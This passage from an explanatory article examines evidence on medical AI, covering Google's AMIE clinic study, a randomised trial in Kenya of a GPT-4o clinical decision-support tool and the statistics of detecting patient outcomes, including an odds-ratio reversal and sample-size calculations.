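The supervising physicians had instructions to stop a chat if the patient might harm themselves or someone else, became very distressed by the AI, might come to clinical harm, or asked to stop. They never did so in 100 completed chats. That sounds like a risk of zero, but a small risk could easily go unseen in so few chats. If the true rate of stops is p, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent chats is

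(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If the true rate of stops were 3%, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. The upper limit of a 95% interval for the rate is therefore about 3%, which would have meant up to 44 stops at this clinic if everyone with an urgent visit had used AMIE. The team would have needed about 3,000 chats without a stop to lower the limit to one in a thousand.

Chats that weren't stopped could also contain mistakes. In one, AMIE described an operation the patient had already had as upcoming. Hits Radio reports that *The Lancet*'s version counted one invented statement and five chats in which a supervisor added clinical information. A clinician later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and the patient became anxious. Top-k accuracy doesn't penalize a long list of diagnoses, but such a list can worry a real patient until the appointment.

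The study also couldn't test whether AMIE can recognise an emergency, which may be the most important safety skill, because clinic staff had already removed the emergency cases. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study could not show how safe AMIE would be without a doctor's close supervision. The researchers agree that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

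#### Patients compared with actors

Because the team reused the questionnaires from its first AMIE study, the clinic results give a rough idea of whether actors' ratings carry over to patients. Patients mostly rated AMIE well for politeness, listening and explaining, but lower than actors had. The difference was clearest for trust, perhaps because actors have no secrets to protect in such a chat. Fewer than half of the patients thought that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy.

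The physician raters also scored AMIE higher than the patients did on all four questions that both groups answered, including empathy. The clinic used a newer version of AMIE than the first study, so a weaker system probably doesn't explain the fall in ratings from actors to patients. The fall suggests that high ratings from actors and specialists overstate how patients will feel about the system.

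Clinicians found AMIE's material helpful in 33 of the 44 visits for which they had read it and answered the questionnaire, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). In 57% of those visits, the clinician thought AMIE had definitely or probably changed what they did. Some said in interviews that patients arrived with their story already organized, which left more time to discuss treatment. But every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group to show whether the visits went better than they would have otherwise. Google announced the paper under the headline *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The "could" is necessary because the claim is based on interviews with ten clinicians and 20 patients, some of whom hadn't yet had their appointment.

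### Two studies in Kenya

To learn whether AI improves care, researchers need to compare patients treated with and without it on an outcome that matters to those patients. Overlapping teams in Kenya have run both a test on vignettes and a trial of this kind. Mwaniki and colleagues compared five LLMs with clinicians on 507 vignettes in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes in Kenya* (2025). Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report the trial, in which clinicians used an LLM with patients, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They cite the vignette test as one of several in poorer countries that demonstrated the models' potential to improve care.

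The trial took place from April to July 2025 in 16 clinics owned by a private company, Penda Health, in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and is not a physician. The team randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with an AI assistant and 51 to work without it.

The assistant, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It read what the officer typed into the patient's electronic record and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it found a problem. The officers didn't have to prompt it, and they could ignore it.

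The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Family physicians who didn't know which officers had the AI decided which events counted as treatment failures. The team enrolled 9,691 patients and had results for 9,347.

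| | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Diagnosis in the record appropriate | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
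| Treatment plan in the record appropriate | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The AI improved the records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, it multiplied the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the plan by about 1.7. In an earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same clinics, Korom and colleagues had also found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors when officers used a nearly identical tool. Anyone who measured only the records would have concluded that the AI improved care.

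The results for patients are much less clear. This may be partly because officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a well-written plan doesn't necessarily mean that the patient received different care. The team found no clear improvement in the particular decisions it examined, such as giving antibiotics for fever, giving malaria drugs without a positive test, or treating newly found high blood pressure. But some of these decisions involved very few patients. Only 59 received a malaria drug, for example, so the study could have missed a real improvement there.

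#### Why the two results point in opposite directions

The first row of the table looks like a mistake. Slightly more patients had a treatment failure with the AI, yet the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 means that the AI lowered the odds by 23%. The odds are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, so the crude ratio is

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

The adjustment turns an 8% increase into a 23% reduction. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. The team randomised officers, not patients, and some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the AI and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

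An invented example with two clinics shows the effect. The AI cuts treatment failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the second clinic has sicker patients, and most of the officers with the AI work there.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Both together | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

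The AI helps in both clinics but looks harmful when their results are combined. Comparing officers mainly with others at the same clinic avoids this error. Agweyu and colleagues also adjusted for differences between individual officers, so one officer with unusually many failures could not dominate the result.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, and it came from the trial's main analysis. But it depends on a statistical model, and a reversal of this size is a reason for caution. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. Their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is less reassuring than it would otherwise be.

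The interval matters more than the choice between 1.08 and 0.77. It runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They write in the abstract that the AI "did not reduce treatment failure", but the trial could not rule out a worthwhile reduction. Their statement that any benefit is probably modest is better supported.

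The same caution applies to the paper's statement that the AI was safe. The paper reports finding no serious harm caused by the AI, but acknowledges that the trial was too small to detect rare harms and had no non-inferiority margin for safety.

#### How many patients an outcome takes

The team planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which would have been a remarkable success for a piece of software. A fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would still spare one patient in 200. With 80% power and the usual 5% threshold, the number of patients needed in each group is

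n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

That is more than twice as many as the trial had, and it would be enough only if patients' results were independent. Patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the sample by 1.5, which raises the requirement to about 16,200 per group, or more than 32,000 patients in all. Simulations that other researchers ran for the team suggested that studying deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients. The team decided not to extend the trial.

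By comparison, the first AMIE study detected a difference in diagnostic accuracy with 159 scenarios. Every scenario in a diagnostic test can show a difference between the AI and the physician, but about 98 of every 100 patients in the primary care trial were going to avoid treatment failure anyway. This is one reason there are so many studies of test scores and so few of outcomes.

#### Assistance is a different question from replacement

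The Kenyan trial compared clinical officers who had an AI with those who didn't. The AI never treated a patient alone, and the officers seldom followed its advice completely. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the AI could be used without a clinician, or whether its own advice was better than the officers' decisions.

The baseline was also care by clinical officers, who have less training than physicians, and this should leave more room for an AI to help. But Penda audits its records regularly and gives its officers feedback, so care there may already have been better than at many Kenyan clinics. Agweyu and colleagues think the AI might have a larger effect where standards are lower. But it might have less effect there if a clinic lacks the drugs or tests the AI recommends.

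The physicians who reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts considered 92% of GPT-4o's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. A newer model would probably give better advice and could improve the remaining 8%, which included 42 alerts with advice that was at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. But it would not by itself get officers to follow the good advice.

### Systems already in use

Companies that run medical chatbots have data on far more patients than any trial. Researchers can use these data to find out what a system does in ordinary conditions, including with problems that vignette writers did not anticipate, but it is much harder to determine from them whether the system helps patients.

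In the Cedars-Sinai study of 461 online visits with real patients, raters preferred the AI's recommendations to the physicians'. But Zeltzer and colleagues, who call the visits "AI-assisted" in their title, compared the AI's initial recommendations with the physicians' final ones. The physicians had talked to the patients after the AI made its recommendations, and the AI may have influenced their recommendations. The raters judged the recommendations on paper, as they would have with a vignette. The study did not compare patients of K Health, the service that supplied the AI, with similar patients who received care without it.

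If a company did make that comparison and found that fewer AI users came back within two weeks, the reason might be better care, or it might be that healthier people choose to use a chatbot. The Boston study shows how strong such selection can be. Its participants were clearly younger than the clinic's other urgent patients, even though researchers phoned people to invite them. The company could adjust statistically for age, which it knows, but not for differences that nobody recorded, such as how worried the patient was.

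Many of these services also involve a lot of human work. The AMIE clinic paper describes Mo, a health advice chatbot run by the company Alan, where a physician has to rate every reply within 15 minutes. Other services pass patients to nurses or have staff check the chats. A good safety record for such a service is evidence about the software and the human work together, so it no longer applies if the company drops the checks.

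Randomised trials avoid the problem of selection, and more of them are appearing. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. The chatbot made consultations more efficient, and people thought their care was better coordinated. These improvements help clinics run better, especially where specialists have only a few minutes for each patient, but a shorter consultation is good for the patient only if nothing important is left out.

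### Where a better diagnosis gets lost

An AI could diagnose much better than clinicians and still make little difference to patients. The following numbers are invented to illustrate how quickly an advantage can shrink. An AI that scores 10 percentage points higher than clinicians on a test might be expected to help 100 of every 1,000 patients.

| Step | Patients still benefiting, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
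| The AI could correct the clinician's diagnosis | 100 |
| The AI receives the facts it needs | 80 |
| The clinician follows the advice | 40 |
| The new diagnosis changes the treatment | 20 |
| The treatment changes the outcome within two weeks | 5 |

None of these steps is especially bad, but together they reduce the advantage from 10 percentage points to half a point. A trial would need 10,800 patients per group to detect an effect of that size. The Kenyan trial's best estimate happens to be half a point as well.

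An AI cannot use facts it never receives, however well it does on vignettes that include them. AI Consult received only what the officer had typed, so if the officer never asked about weight loss, the AI could not take it into account. AMIE asked its own questions, but in Boston it had no access to old records and could not examine anyone.

The advice then has to change what the clinician does. In the 1,000 red alerts that the physicians reviewed, officers followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases. This looks like a know-do gap in which a machine supplies the knowledge. Some officers may have had good reasons that don't appear in the record, such as a patient who could not afford a test. Still, such frequent departures from the advice could hide a considerable improvement in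 its quality.

Sometimes the right diagnosis leads to the same treatment as the wrong one. For example, two viral infections may both be treated with rest and fluids. In other cases the treatment changes but the patient would have recovered anyway, as most people with new symptoms in primary care do. At Penda, only 20 of every 1,000 patients without the AI had a treatment failure, so even a perfect system could have prevented at most 20 of these failures per 1,000 patients.

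Part of the loss may come from the measure. If a clinician finds and treats a person's high blood pressure this month, that person will feel no different in two weeks but may avoid a stroke in ten years. Agweyu and colleagues accept that 14 days may have been too short to capture such effects. In this trial, though, a longer follow-up might not have found much, because officers with the AI diagnosed new high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed, compared with 5.5% for officers without it.

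An AI can also help in ways that a diagnostic score doesn't measure. Patients of officers who had the AI spent an average of $0.15 less on antibiotics, while running the model cost about $0.04 per patient. The proportion of patients with fever who received antibiotics hardly changed, so the officers may have chosen cheaper drugs. The team didn't look at spending until after the trial, and the $0.04 leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system. Still, a cheaper prescription that works equally well benefits a patient who pays for every tablet, even if the diagnosis stays the same.
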